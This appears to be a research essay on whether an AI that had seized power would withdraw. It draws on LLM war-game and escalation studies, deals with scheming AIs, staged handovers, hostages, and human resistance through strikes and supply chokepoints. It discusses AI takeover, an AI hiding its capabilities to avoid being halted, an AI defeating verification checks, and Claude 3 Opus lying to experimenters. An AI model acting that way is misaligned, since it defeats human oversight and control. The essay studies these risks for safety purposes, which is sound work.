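The rules of Payne's game offer another explanation. After each turn, the side that chose the more aggressive action gained territory, and it gained more when the gap between the two actions was bigger. A side won outright if its lead became large enough. Otherwise, the side with more territory won when time ran out. Surrender ended the game in defeat. Fighting wore down both sides' forces, but these losses didn't count against the winner. The two sides could not end the game by agreeing to peace.

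Surrender was worth nothing in these games and damage mattered only if it affected who won, so under the withdrawal rule even a side with a 1% chance of winning should fight on, regardless of the destruction. The models often had much better chances than that. In eight of the 21 games, the eventual winner had been well behind at some point.

The prompts also discouraged concessions. In one scenario, allies would defect if the leader backed down. In another, backing down would bring a declining power challenges around the world, and in a third, defeat meant prison or execution for the country's leaders. None of the seven scenarios described a benefit from conceding. A human leader who believed these briefings might also have refused to concede, like the leaders Goemans studied who kept fighting because they expected punishment.

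The scoring explains why the models made no large concessions better than it explains why they made no small ones. The symbolic gesture scored −5 on a scale that ran up to 1,000, so it would have given up very little territory. The models couldn't see the scores, but they could see that the gesture was only symbolic. GPT-5.2's restraint in games without a deadline is also hard to explain as an attempt to win, because the model kept losing them. Payne thinks its training may have taught it to treat avoiding escalation as a goal in itself.

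We therefore can't tell from Payne's results whether these models would leave a war that cost more than it was worth, because the rules never put them in one. The results do suggest that the models weren't simply maximizing their chance of winning.

*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a war game in which AI players set their own goals and could make any move. Two nuclear-armed states in a border dispute avoided war, and did so again after one of them received new tactical nuclear weapons. The players used nuclear weapons only after the researchers told the side with the new weapons to resolve the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson suspect that this objective caused the escalation, but they ran each version only a few times. The last version may be the closest comparison to a misaligned AI, which would also have an objective. But a misaligned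 AI's goals might also give it other uses for its resources, while an instruction to win one dispute does not.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models for single decisions rather than whole games, and collected about 380,000 answers. In crisis scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time. One of the eight was GPT-5.2, which had used them in 64% of its games in Payne's study. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because a game gives a model many chances to escalate.

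The mildest option in these crisis scenarios was not to escalate, so the scenarios didn't test whether models would make concessions. But in a small follow-up on arms control, the researchers let models reject the listed options and suggest their own. The models did so in 14 of 24 answers, each time proposing to cooperate on certain conditions. Payne's list of actions had no concession that depended on the other side making one too, and the models might have accepted that kind more easily.

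### A failing investment

*Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025) studied escalation of commitment, the tendency to invest more in a failing project because of what one has already invested. It reported 6,500 trials with OpenAI's o4-mini, based on a classic psychology experiment in which people were most likely to keep investing in a failing division if they had chosen it themselves.

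The model played a financial executive who invested $10 million in one of two company divisions and, five years later, had another $20 million to split between them. It gave the division it had first chosen an average of $4.65 million if that division had done badly, compared with $14.41 million if it had done well. When a predecessor had made the first investment, the model gave a failing division slightly more, $5.18 million, so having made the investment itself didn't make the model more committed.

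This is roughly how an expected-value maximizer should behave, although the task had no correct split to compare with the model's. However, *CogBias* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that language models recommended continuing failing projects when the prompt mentioned sunk costs, even if stopping had the higher expected value.

o4-mini also behaved very differently when Barkett and colleagues gave it a personal stake. In 2,000 trials, it played a finance executive who had championed a now-failing division for more than twenty years. The character was going through a divorce, had a child's college tuition to pay, and risked losing both job and reputation. With $50 million to divide, the model gave the failing division an average of 69%.

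That looks like a serious bias, but the executive also owned stock options tied to the failing division, and so might have gained from funding it even if the company lost. The researchers changed all these details at once, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from pride and how much from money.

### Why the two studies differ

| | Investment task, ordinary executive | Investment task, executive with a personal stake | Nuclear crisis |
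|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit of giving up | More money for the better division | More money for the better division, at a personal cost | None in the rules |
| Opponent who gains from it | No | No | Yes |
| Number of decisions | Two | One | Up to 40 |
| Role to defend | Job under scrutiny | Twenty years of support for the division | Leader who must not look weak |
| Result | 23% of the money to the failing division | 69% to the failing division | No concessions |

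In the investment task, a dollar taken from one division goes to the other, so the retreat value is easy to see. In Payne's game, giving up territory frees nothing for another purpose, and the enemy gets what the model gives up.

A leader who faces the same opponent repeatedly also has a reason to seem stubborn. The investment task gives no such reason, because it has no opponent who could take advantage of a retreat.

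But the model playing the executive with a personal stake still favored the failing division, even though it had no opponent and made only one decision. A role to defend and a financial interest were therefore enough, together, to change the result. The two studies also used different models, so we can't be sure how much each difference in design mattered.

A ruling AI might see a territory as one investment among many, or it might think that leaving would encourage its enemies elsewhere. The investment results are better evidence about the first case, and Payne's results are better evidence about the second.

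### Several copies deciding together

Barkett and colleagues also had two copies of o4-mini discuss a failing investment for three rounds before making a decision. When the copies were equal partners, they escalated in 99.2% of 251 trials. When one made the decision and the other only advised, they escalated in 46.2% of 249 trials.

The paper doesn't report a comparable rate for the model acting alone. But in 500 trials, a single model that had chosen the failing division never gave it more than $8 million of the $20 million. It therefore never escalated, if escalation means giving that division most of the money.

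The exact size of the effect is uncertain. The paper gives average allocations of 46.2% and 99.2% for the two groups, which would make the overall average about 73%, but it reports 48.7%. The group averages are identical to the escalation rates, so they may be a mistake in the table. It's also unclear why the discussion had this effect. The copies may have reinforced each other's arguments, or each may have been reluctant to challenge an equal.

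If the result holds up, it complicates the idea that a swarm of identical copies would behave as a unitary actor. The copies could have the same goals and still stay in a losing war that a single copy would have left. An AI could reduce this risk by giving one copy the final decision, although that arrangement still led to escalation in almost half of the trials.

A single model might also behave like a group. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) proposes that a model's inconsistent choices may come from combining several rankings, each consistent by itself. Suppose an AI contains three rankings of its options:

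- Hold on, then share power, then leave.
- Share power, then leave, then hold on.
- Leave, then hold on, then share power.

If the majority decides, the AI would rather keep power than share it, rather share it than leave, and rather leave than keep it, so its decision depends on which options it compares. Such an AI has no voters or soldiers, but it has more than one set of goals.

### Are models' preferences consistent?

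An expected-value maximizer can't have circular preferences. Mazeika and colleagues argued in 2025 that language models' preferences become more consistent as the models become more capable. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, found the same trend in 20 models that had to carry out the tasks they chose. More capable models had stronger preferences and fewer circular ones. They were also more likely to choose the shorter version of a tedious task, so their preferences affected what they did as well as what they said.

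In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) used a harder test and got worse results. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 statements, ordered from least to most desirable, and asked models to choose between each version and 30 unrelated statements. A consistent model should never choose a better version less often than a worse one. On average, models met this standard in 59.5% of cases, and the best, Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning, met it in 80.1%. Turning on reasoning made all three sizes of GPT-5.4 more consistent, but the largest was less consistent than the middle one.

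The test is strict because a model fails if it chooses a version 50% of the time and a slightly better one 48% of the time. Most choices moved in the right direction overall. Models also picked the better version 97% of the time when they compared two versions directly. An AI with this kind of inconsistency would probably respond to a large increase in the cost of an occupation, but a small increase might have no effect or even make it more likely to stay.

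A model's preferences may be consistent across choices without affecting what it does elsewhere. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, worked out how seven models ranked various outcomes, such as saving lives in different countries. The rankings predicted 94% of further choices. The researchers then told the models that if their writing won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. Judges preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome only 51.2% of the time, no better than chance.

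When the prompt urged the models to try hard, judges preferred the resulting writing 77% of the time, which shows that the models could have done better work. A model may therefore prefer one outcome to another without working harder to achieve it. The case for withdrawal holds only if an AI's preferences guide its actions as well as its answers.

The same model can also give different answers to the same question. In the nuclear scenarios that Jensen and colleagues used, models answered only 43% of the crisis prompts the same way all five times. For 24% of the prompts, they chose a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others.

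Inconsistency could matter a lot in a long occupation. Suppose an AI has a 2% chance each month of irreversibly deciding to leave. It would have about a 64% chance of leaving within 50 months, even if staying was the better choice throughout. But it could also decide just as haphazardly to destroy the resistance.

### When agents give up on tasks

AI agents, models that carry out tasks in many steps, often keep going after they have little chance of success. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) reports that simple classifiers can already predict an agent's eventual failure from the model's internal activity in the first round.

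*BAGEN* (2026) finds that models also recognize failure late and tend to stay optimistic. The paper tests asking agents at each step whether they can still finish, and stopping them if they say no. This cut the text agents processed in failed attempts by 28% to 64%, and lowered the overall success rate by only 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

In terms of the withdrawal rule, these agents have some idea of their chance of success but don't use it well to decide when to stop. Continuing may still make sense from the agent's point of view. The company running the agent pays for the computing, so if the agent's goal doesn't count that expense, its running cost is zero and it should continue as long as it has any chance of success and nothing better to do. A ruling AI would be using up its own resources, which gives it a reason to stop that these agents may lack.

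Models also have trouble judging when not to act. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of similar tasks. In each pair, the agent should carry out one task and hold back from the other. The best model got both right in 59.5% of pairs. On 36% of the tasks that called for action, all 17 models succeeded, compared with only 9% of the tasks that called for holding back. Declining to start a task is different from abandoning a campaign, but a tendency to act when holding back is right could make both harder.

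### What role-play can show about a future AI

A model playing a president loses nothing of its own if it loses the war, whereas a future misaligned AI would have its own goals and could lose real factories and computers. We also can't learn from role-play how much that AI would value control or what it would expect after giving it up, because the prompt sets both for the role the model plays.

A model may also repeat history instead of reasoning about the situation. In League and Dawson's games about the Napoleonic Wars, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever else had happened. The leaders and weapons in Payne's study loosely resembled those of the early Cold War, so the models may have drawn on what they had read about it. Payne replies that the three models behaved very differently in the same roles, which shows that the setting alone didn't determine their choices. But models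 with different training could also draw different lessons from the same history.

Role-play is better evidence of how easily a model's behavior changes. o4-mini cut funding to a failing division in one role and favored a failing division in another. If developers built a future AI from a similar model, it might take on the character of a ruler who never retreats, even when retreating would serve its goals better. But it might correct such habits as it became more capable, since they would waste its resources.

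League and Dawson propose running one model through one scenario a few hundred times, varying whether it sets its own goals and whether it chooses from a list of moves. A test of withdrawal would also have to count damage as a loss and give retreat some value. In the earlier example with a prize of 100 and a retreat value of 30, a maximizer should leave once the running cost exceeds about 2.1 per period. Researchers could check whether a model leaves near that point, and whether it still does when it has a reputation to defend or another copy to consult.

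## What could make a retreat safe for the AI and believable to people

An AI that would be better off leaving might still stay, because people could attack it once it had given up the means to defend itself. People, in turn, worry that the AI will come back. Some arrangements protect the AI and others reassure people, but few do both.

### Handing over control in stages

Suppose an AI agrees to give people back territory they value at 100. In exchange, they let it ship equipment to a refuge beyond their reach, giving up the 20 they could have gained by seizing the equipment. If the AI hands over all the territory first, people can then seize the equipment too.

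Now suppose the two sides split the deal into ten steps. At each step the AI hands over territory worth 10 to people, and they then let through a shipment, which leaves them 2 worse off. If they seize the first shipment, they save 2, but the AI stops and they lose the nine remaining steps, worth 8 each, or 72 in total. Even at the ninth step, they would save 2 and lose 8.

The tenth step is harder because once people have all the territory, they lose nothing by seizing the last shipment. An AI that foresees this won't make the tenth handover. The ninth step then becomes the last, and the same reasoning rules out that step and every earlier one. The deal holds only if people would still lose something by cheating at the end. Future trade with the AI worth 0.2 per period would be enough. With a discount factor of 0.95, that trade is worth 4 today, twice what people would save by cheating.

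Each side must also be able to tell whether the other has cheated. If people could seize a shipment secretly, a 3% chance of detection would deter them at the first step, when they have 72 to lose. At the ninth step, when they have less to lose, the chance would have to be more than 25%. The checks therefore have to become more reliable as the deal nears its end.

The AI may have reasons to defeat the checks. Mohseni shows that if people would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, even an AI that shared their goals might hide its abilities. Suppose continuing is worth 50 to the AI and a test would catch the deception 80% of the time. Hiding then has an expected gain of 10, so the AI hides if it would lose less than that by doing so. A staged retreat has the same weakness if people would call off the retreat when they learned how much power the AI still had.

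Splitting the deal fails if one step gives people power over everything else. Suppose the sixth handover includes access to the AI's weights (the numbers that store what it learned in training), which people could use to disable the AI and take the remaining territory at once. Keeping the deal would then be worth 30 to people: four more steps worth 8 each, minus 2 for the shipment they now owe. Breaking it would be worth 40, because they would get the same territory without letting any more equipment leave.

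Smaller steps don't solve this. If the AI handed over its weights in ten pieces, the jump in power would still come with whichever piece made them usable. Leaving the weights until last doesn't help either, because people could then disable the AI in its refuge without losing any further handovers. The AI could keep its weights out of the deal, but people would then have to trust a system they couldn't inspect.

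### Hostages and automatic penalties

Giving up resources as a gesture of goodwill might not reassure people. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince rivals that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They argue that an aggressive government gains more than a peaceful one by avoiding a preventive attack, so it would be willing to make the same upfront sacrifices to seem peaceful. A retreating AI has the same problem. If safety from attack is worth 30 units of resources to an AI that means to stay away and 70 to one that is regrouping, either would give up 20 to get it. The sacrifice would therefore reassure people only if it also made a return harder.

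A penalty that the AI incurs only if it returns is more informative. In an escrow arrangement, a third party holds something valuable, and the owner loses it if they break the deal. Patell and Guest suggest keeping AI chips in a foreign country, where the owner could still use them remotely but the host could seize or destroy them. A retreating AI could similarly leave some of its data centers where people could seize or destroy them.

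Suppose the AI would gain 40 by returning. If people were certain to destroy the data centers in response, the threat would deter the AI only if it valued the data centers at more than 40. If the AI had a 20% chance of recapturing them first, it would have to value them at more than 50. Destroying the data centers as soon as an attack begins makes recapture harder, because the AI would have to strike two targets at the same time.

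The size of the hostage is hard to set in advance. An amount that matters today could be trivial to an AI whose economy had grown a hundredfold, so the hostage might have to be a fixed share of the AI's computing power. People also couldn't safely give the hostage back, because the AI could wait until then to return, so Patell and Guest favor chips that their owner can go on using.

Whoever holds a hostage can also be tempted to keep it. If people could run the data centers themselves, they might invent a violation to keep them. A better hostage would be something worth a lot to the AI but very little to people, such as machines that people could destroy but not operate.

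Patell and Guest also consider a mechanism that would automatically destroy or lock a country's key assets if it detected a first strike. A similar device could deter an AI even if people would be too frightened to punish it themselves. But the device might go off by mistake. In the earlier example, where a safe refuge was worth 40 to the AI, a 1% chance per period that a false alarm destroyed the refuge would reduce its value to about 34 and raise the AI's breaking cost from 1.1 to 1.7. If people could trigger the device deliberately, the AI would in effect have accepted an off-switch. If the AI could secretly disable it, people might not find out until the AI returned.

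### Guarantors and a protected refuge

Outside guarantors helped make civil war settlements last in Walter's study, and they could make an AI's retreat less risky for people. In the earlier example, people should attack a retreating AI if they think there is more than a 10% chance that it is regrouping, because they would lose 90 by leaving a regrouping AI alone. If a guarantor could limit that loss to 30, people could leave the AI alone even if the chance that it was regrouping were as high as 25%.

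The guarantor would also have to stop people from attacking the AI. Foreign governments might be willing to resist an AI that tried to return, but not to defend it after it retreated. Another AI might be strong enough to do both, but people would then have to trust that AI. Mohseni similarly argues that if laws still bind an AI after people have lost their leverage, either another AI enforces them, in which case it matters whether that AI cares about people, or the constraint is inside the AI, which is a form of alignment.

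Goldstein suggests giving AIs a territory of their own, such as Antarctica. Weapons would make such a refuge safer for the AI but more dangerous to people. The table below shows this conflict for a refuge that yields 2 units per period, assuming that leaving a sincere AI alone is worth 10 more to people than attacking it.

| Refuge | Risk of destruction per period | Breaking cost | People's loss if the AI is regrouping | Highest chance of regrouping people would accept |
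|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unarmed | 20% | 4.2 | 30 | 25% |
| Lightly armed | 5% | 3.0 | 90 | 10% |
| Heavily armed | 1% | 1.7 | 190 | 5% |
| Purely defensive weapons | 1% | 1.7 | 30 | 25% |

If people thought there was an 8% chance that the AI was regrouping, they would leave it alone in a lightly armed refuge but attack it in a heavily armed one, even though that is where it would be most willing to go.

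Purely defensive weapons would avoid this conflict. Patell and Guest discuss "active shields", Eric Drexler's idea for weapons that could fire only in response to aggression, but they consider it speculative. Designers would have to define aggression in terms a machine could detect, and people would have to make sure that the AI had no other weapons. An AI with factories in its refuge could also build ordinary weapons later.

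### Lines both sides can recognize

People and the AI would also need to agree on what counts as a return. Goldstein uses the economist Thomas Schelling's idea of a focal point, a solution that stands out so clearly that each side expects the other to choose it. For example, players who win a prize if they all guess the same positive number tend to choose 1. Coastlines, rivers and the distinction between nuclear and other weapons have helped limit human wars in a similar way.

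In Goldstein's example, each side chooses between limited and total war. If both choose limited war, each gets a payoff of 0.4, and if both choose total war, each gets 0.1. If only one chooses total war, it gets 0.3 and the other gets nothing. Each side should therefore limit the war if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do so. An obvious stopping place can create that expectation even without negotiations.

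Many of these stopping places work because both sides can break the rule in the same way, which isn't possible if only one side has cities. Goldstein's remedy adapts a 1955 proposal by the physicist Leo Szilard. A published "price list" would match each human city to a computing cluster that the AI would lose for attacking it.

Some withdrawals have clearer boundaries than others. After an AI left an island, people would know it had broken the deal if its machines returned. A limit of 5% of a region's computing power would be much less clear, because an AI using 5.1% might have made a measurement error or might be testing whether anyone would respond.

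### Legal rights for AIs

A retreat would be more attractive to the AI if it could earn a living afterwards. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, and Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to make contracts and own property. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* quotes Salib on agents without power: "If you have no cooperative options, it just leaves the uncooperative one." Corporations already have these rights, so an AI wouldn't need to be conscious to have them.

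Salib and Goldstein begin with a game in which people and an AI can attack or ignore each other. Each gets 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Attacking is therefore better for each side whatever the other does.

Trade can change this. Suppose peace also lets each side earn 110 per period from trade, which is worth 2,200 at a discount factor of 0.95. Peace is then worth 5,200, more than the 5,000 from a surprise attack. But a side that expects an attack should still attack, since attacking would get it 1,000 instead of nothing. Legal rights can therefore make peace possible without guaranteeing it.

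The benefit also depends on the AI continuing to need people. If its gains from trade fell to 90 per period, peace would be worth only 4,800 and a surprise attack would again be worth more. Mohseni expects these gains to disappear as AIs become independent of people. Salib and Goldstein leave the most capable AIs out of their analysis because those AIs might not need anything from people.

An AI might also doubt that its property would be safe. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* says that people defend each other's property partly because they might be the next to lose theirs, and that they may not feel the same about an AI's property. An AI that had recently ruled them would probably get even less sympathy. White farmers in Zimbabwe had legal rights and still lost their land two decades after giving up power.

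### Deals with AIs too weak to take over

Researchers have considered the problem of trust in more detail for AIs that haven't taken over. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris, 2025) proposes paying a misaligned AI that has no more than about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future and expects more capable systems to replace it. The AI would reveal its misalignment or stop sabotaging safety research. In return, its developer would give money to a foundation whose trustees represented the AI's interests. Most of the money would stay invested until people had tools good enough to judge whether the AI had kept its side of the deal.

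Because of the foundation, the AI doesn't have to rely mainly on the company that wants its help. A similar body could hold property for a retreating AI, though the AI would need to believe that a future government wouldn't seize the property.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic tried a small deal with a real model, Claude 3 Opus. They tested whether it would stop lying to experimenters if it could object to tasks it didn't want to do. Some versions included a donation of up to $4,000 to causes it chose. Transformer reports that Claude accepted more than 75% of the time and that the researchers paid the money. But offering money changed Claude's behavior no more than letting it take its objection directly to Fish.

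An AI has good reasons to doubt human offers. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* points out that people routinely lie to AIs in tests and that developers have extensive control over what AIs see and believe. An AI may also forget a negotiation while the people involved keep whatever it revealed. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* proposes that companies adopt a policy against deceiving AIs about deals. *A taxonomy of barriers* favors payments that an AI can check soon and people can't take back.

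A ruling AI would have less reason to worry about faked evidence, because it would control its own sensors and records. But it would still have to judge whether people would keep a promise for decades, and it would want much more than a donation.

Lukas Finnveden's *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs* gives a rough example of how doubt reduces the value of an offer. Suppose people sincerely offer an AI half of all future resources. There may be only a 50% chance that they follow through, and the AI may halve the value again because it can't fully trust the evidence. The offer is then worth 12.5% of all resources to the AI, so it might deter a takeover attempt with a 10% chance of success but not one with much better odds.

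With the same doubts, even a promise of everything would be worth only 25% of what it offered. An AI already in control, with a 90% chance of keeping it, would refuse unless it valued extra resources much less than the first few or resistance had made control far less valuable. *Dealmaking (AI)*, a short overview of this research, lists the AI's lack of a decisive strategic advantage among the field's usual assumptions.

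People would have trouble checking the AI's promises too. *A taxonomy of barriers* predicts that they could fairly easily verify evidence of misalignment, but would find it much harder to verify a promise not to take over. In a retreat, people could confirm that they had received a power station, but not that the AI would never try to take it back.

### Commitments only an AI could make

AIs might be able to make promises that people can't. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes two AIs dividing a resource. Before they bargain, each can commit to a program, a procedure that decides what to demand based on information about the other's program. One program might demand everything if it could prove that the other side would give in, and otherwise accept no less than half. An AI can also make a partial commitment, for example by leaving later decisions to a successor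 trained to follow a particular decision theory.

A retreating AI could use this ability to hand control to a successor that would defend the refuge but never leave it. If people could verify that the successor would behave this way, and that no other version of the AI existed, they might not need a hostage or a guarantor.

But DiGiovanni's model assumes that both parties are AIs and that their commitments are fully credible. DiGiovanni defines credibility relative to the audience, so a commitment that convinces another AI might not convince people. People could ask an AI they trusted to inspect the successor, but that AI would then have the same power over the deal as a guarantor.

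Patell and Guest describe similar difficulties for governments. Inspectors would have to establish that the known AI systems were safe and that no secret ones existed. They would also need assurance that a safe system wouldn't help build an unsafe successor.

The ability to make commitments can also cause conflict. If one AI commits to taking at least 70% of a resource and the other to taking at least 50%, no division satisfies both. A ruling AI and resisters could get stuck in the same way if each tried to commit first.

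### Why people would need to prepare early

Mohseni argues that people should build commitment devices while they can still halt an AI's growth. In the model, people make an agreement with an AI and then decide whether to let it become more capable and independent. Suppose the first agreement gives people 40 and the AI 60. If the AI keeps growing, there will be 200 to divide, but it will be strong enough to leave people only 15. People should therefore halt it, although both sides would prefer to let it grow and split the 200 so that people got 60 and the AI got 140.

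If the AI could bind itself in advance to giving people 60, they would have no reason to halt it. Without that commitment, it would have no reason to offer them more than 15 once it had grown. Whatever mechanism bound the AI would have to keep working even if the AI became better than its designers at finding ways around it.

People under an AI's rule would already have lost the power to halt its growth. Any new way to make promises binding would depend on the leverage they had left, including the costs they could impose by resisting. But an AI that wanted to leave would also need promises from people, because it would soon be the weaker side. It would therefore have its own reason to help build something that bound both sides.

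Before any takeover, people could prepare some of what the AI would need by setting up the foundation, deciding how the law should treat an AI's property, and keeping their promises in small deals with AIs that pose little danger. Redwood Research suggests that a well-known foundation would appear in the data used to train later AIs. A ruling AI might then have evidence of how people treat the AIs they make deals with, and that evidence would be harder to dismiss than a promise made during a war.

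## What resisters would need to impose, and whether they could

A safe retreat gives an AI somewhere to go, but it will go there only if staying is worse. Resisters who want to make staying worse need costs that meet four conditions:

- The costs must exceed the breaking cost, above which leaving is worth more to the AI than fighting on.
- They must grow with the AI's output, or they will become too small to matter.
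- They must continue when the AI tries to suppress the people imposing them.
- They must stop if the AI leaves, or it gains nothing by leaving.

### Punishment and denial

Thomas Schelling's *Arms and Influence* (1966) distinguishes brute force, which takes something from an opponent, from coercion, which makes the opponent hand it over. Coercion depends on harm that the opponent can still avoid. People would need to coerce an AI only if they couldn't defeat it, and coercion would then be their only way to regain control.

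Schelling also distinguished between deterrence, which discourages an opponent from acting, and compellence, which makes it change what it is already doing. A deterrent threat that works can be a small burden on whoever makes it, because they don't have to carry it out. Compellence often means starting the harm and keeping it up until the opponent gives way. Getting a ruling AI to leave is compellence, so resisters would bear the burden of carrying out their threat long before they knew whether it would work.

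In *Bombing to Win* (1996), the political scientist Robert Pape used the history of strategic bombing to study which kinds of coercion succeed. Pape argues that a government gives in when the expected costs of resisting exceed the expected benefits. An attacker can raise the costs by hurting civilians, which Pape calls punishment, or reduce the government's chance of getting what it is fighting for, called denial.

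Pape found that punishment with conventional bombs rarely worked, because governments accept heavy civilian suffering for goals they think important. Denial worked better when it ruined the opponent's military strategy. American bombing failed to coerce North Vietnam between 1965 and 1968, when the North and its allies were mostly fighting a guerrilla war that needed few supplies. In 1972 the North attacked with tanks and heavy weapons, which needed far more fuel and ammunition, and Pape argues that bombing then helped win concessions.

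A later statistical study by Michael Horowitz and Dan Reiter supports Pape. Bombing was more likely to succeed when the target's military was vulnerable, but civilian vulnerability made no difference. Critics object that the two strategies are hard to separate, since the loss of a railway hurts both an army and a city. Japan surrendered in 1945 after firebombing, a blockade, two atomic bombs and a Soviet attack. Pape attributes the surrender mainly to Japan's military weakness, while many historians give more weight to the atomic bombs. Studies of bombing also leave out cases where the opponent gave in to a threat of punishment before any bombing started.

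Pape later argued that weak groups had used suicide attacks, a form of punishment, to win some concessions from democracies. But those attacks put pressure on voters, and a unitary AI has no voters.

Pape's explanation for the failure of punishment doesn't fit a unitary AI either, because the AI bears every loss itself. Punishment could therefore work better against an AI than against a government, if resisters could do enough damage. Denial has a different advantage. The withdrawal rule multiplies the value of control by the AI's chance of ending the resistance, so a very small chance can offset a very large value.

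Suppose secure control is worth 1,000 to an AI, its retreat value is 10 and its discount factor is 0.95. If it has a 5% chance of ending the resistance in each period, resisters have to impose a running cost of more than 49 to make it retreat. If they become so hard to eliminate that its chance falls to 0.1%, a running cost of about 0.5 is enough.

Resisters can't make the AI leave just by surviving, though. They have to make the territory unprofitable as well as impossible to pacify. Suppose the AI earns 4 per period from a territory it can't pacify and loses 3 to the resistance. Its profit of 1 per period is worth 20 if it continues forever, which is more than the 10 the AI would have after leaving.

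### Refusing to work and doing damage

People can make a territory unprofitable for the AI by withholding what it needs or damaging what it has. Withholding meets more of the four conditions, at least while the AI depends on people. If every new factory needs workers, the AI loses more from a strike as its output grows. Killing the strikers wouldn't get the work done, and a strike can end as soon as the AI leaves.

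A strike can also make leaving more attractive, because people can offer to work for the AI again after it gives up control. In the original example, an offer that raised the AI's retreat value from 10 to 30 would cut its breaking cost from about 4 to about 2.1.

Damage can hurt an AI that doesn't need people, but it may also destroy what the AI would have taken with it. Suppose the AI has a refuge worth 40, which gives it a breaking cost of 1.1. A running cost of 2 is above that and should make it leave. But if the same campaign halves the value of the refuge, the breaking cost rises to about 3, and the AI stays. Resisters who can choose what to damage should therefore spare whatever would make retreat worthwhile.

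Some kinds of pressure also work faster than others. A data center without electricity stops when its reserves run out, but an AI that can't get new chips can keep using its old ones. If 10% of them failed each year, it would still have 59% of its computing power after five years. People would have to keep refusing to supply chips throughout that time, while the AI looked for a way to make its own.

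### How many people an AI would need

Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organization METR, guesses that keeping today's AI running takes tens of millions of people, including those who mine materials, make chips, run power stations and work in data centers. Nobody has counted them. *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, by Cotra and Lee, discusses when the number might reach zero.

Planned Obsolescence, Cotra's newsletter, describes a self-sufficient AI population as one that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every person died. It would need robots to maintain its power supply, mine raw materials and build new chips. Cotra thinks such a population might exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI, puts the chance at less than 10% within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years.

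Cotra and Lee disagree partly about what holds robots back. Cotra thinks it is mainly their limited intelligence, which is improving quickly. Lee puts more weight on their bodies, especially their hands and how often the robots need repair. Lee also points to unwritten knowledge. If everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. Cotra replies that companies have a financial reason to train AI on this knowledge, and that a very capable AI could work much of it out by trial and error.

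Even if AI became intelligent enough first, someone would still have to build the robots. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, with output doubling every six months. The current supply of precision gears would limit production to about 500,000 a year. If demand surged at the end of 2027 because robots could do most manual work, they think factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million.

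If each robot lasted two years, making 3 million a year would sustain 6 million working robots, and making 10 million a year would sustain 20 million. Even 20 million is fewer than the number of people AI may need now, if the true number is near the middle of Cotra's range. But a robot might work longer hours than a person, and simpler machines could do many of the jobs. Denain and Rivière also leave out robots that build other robots, and they assume that ordinary human managers run the expansion. On these figures, even an AI with the intelligence to do without people would probably still need them for some years, unless it found a faster route, such as the microscopic self-copying machines that Cotra considers possible.

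The workers who could delay an AI's independence by refusing to build robots are a much smaller group than the workers those robots would replace. Denain and Rivière estimate that factories making 10 million humanoids a year would need 40,000 to 120,000 staff, not counting their suppliers. A refusal could preserve everyone else's leverage, but the AI would also have to win over or coerce far fewer people to get the robots built.

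An AI's dependence on Earth's industry would probably fall in stages. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) argues that even an AI building its own industry in space would benefit from Earth's factories and equipment for most of the process, though it would gradually need them less.

The number of people an AI needs can also fall much faster than the damage they could do by refusing to work. Lee expects robots to take over 95% to 99% of many jobs while people do the rest, such as repairing a machine or carrying parts to it. If nothing gets finished without the human part, the AI still depends almost entirely on people, and the remaining workers would have enormous leverage. But Cotra warns that once an AI needs only thousands or hundreds of people, it might get by with a few who help willingly or under coercion. Lee doubts the number would fall that low before robots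 replaced people entirely, because the work is spread over so many places that each need someone on site, such as a mine in Chile.

### Why suppliers have to act together

An AI can depend completely on human labor without any particular worker having leverage over it. Mohseni shows that if several identical groups can supply what an AI needs, each gets only what it would have had without a deal, however badly the AI needs the supply.

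Suppose electricity is worth 100 to an AI, and either of two towns could provide all of it. Each town would rather supply it at any price above 5 than refuse. If one asks for 50, the other will accept 40, and they will keep undercutting each other until the price is close to 5. If they agreed to bargain together, they could ask for almost 100. They could also demand that the AI give up control, but only if neither would accept a private deal.

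Automation makes this kind of agreement harder. Suppose an AI has ten mines and needs the output of any seven. Workers at four mines have to strike together to leave it short. If automation elsewhere reduces its needs to two mines, the AI still depends on miners, but workers at nine mines have to strike. If each mine has an independent 80% chance of holding out, the chance that enough hold out falls from more than 99% to about 38%.

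A group that controls a chokepoint, an input with no ready substitute, is in a much better position. Globaia, which maps the AI supply chain, lists 109 critical stages in 15 countries. It counts 32 of them as chokepoints because one company, country or site controls most of the world's supply. A ruling AI might already have taken over many of these sites, in which case the chokepoint would be the people who knew how to run them.

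Using a chokepoint encourages the other side to find a way around it. According to the IMF's *Inside the AI-Led Resource Race* (2025), China refines 80% to 90% of the world's silicon, gallium and rare earths. It restricted exports of gallium and germanium in 2023 and has since added other metals. Importing regions have responded with recycling programs and alliances with resource-rich countries in Africa and Latin America. After one strike, an AI would have the same reason to find substitutes before the next.

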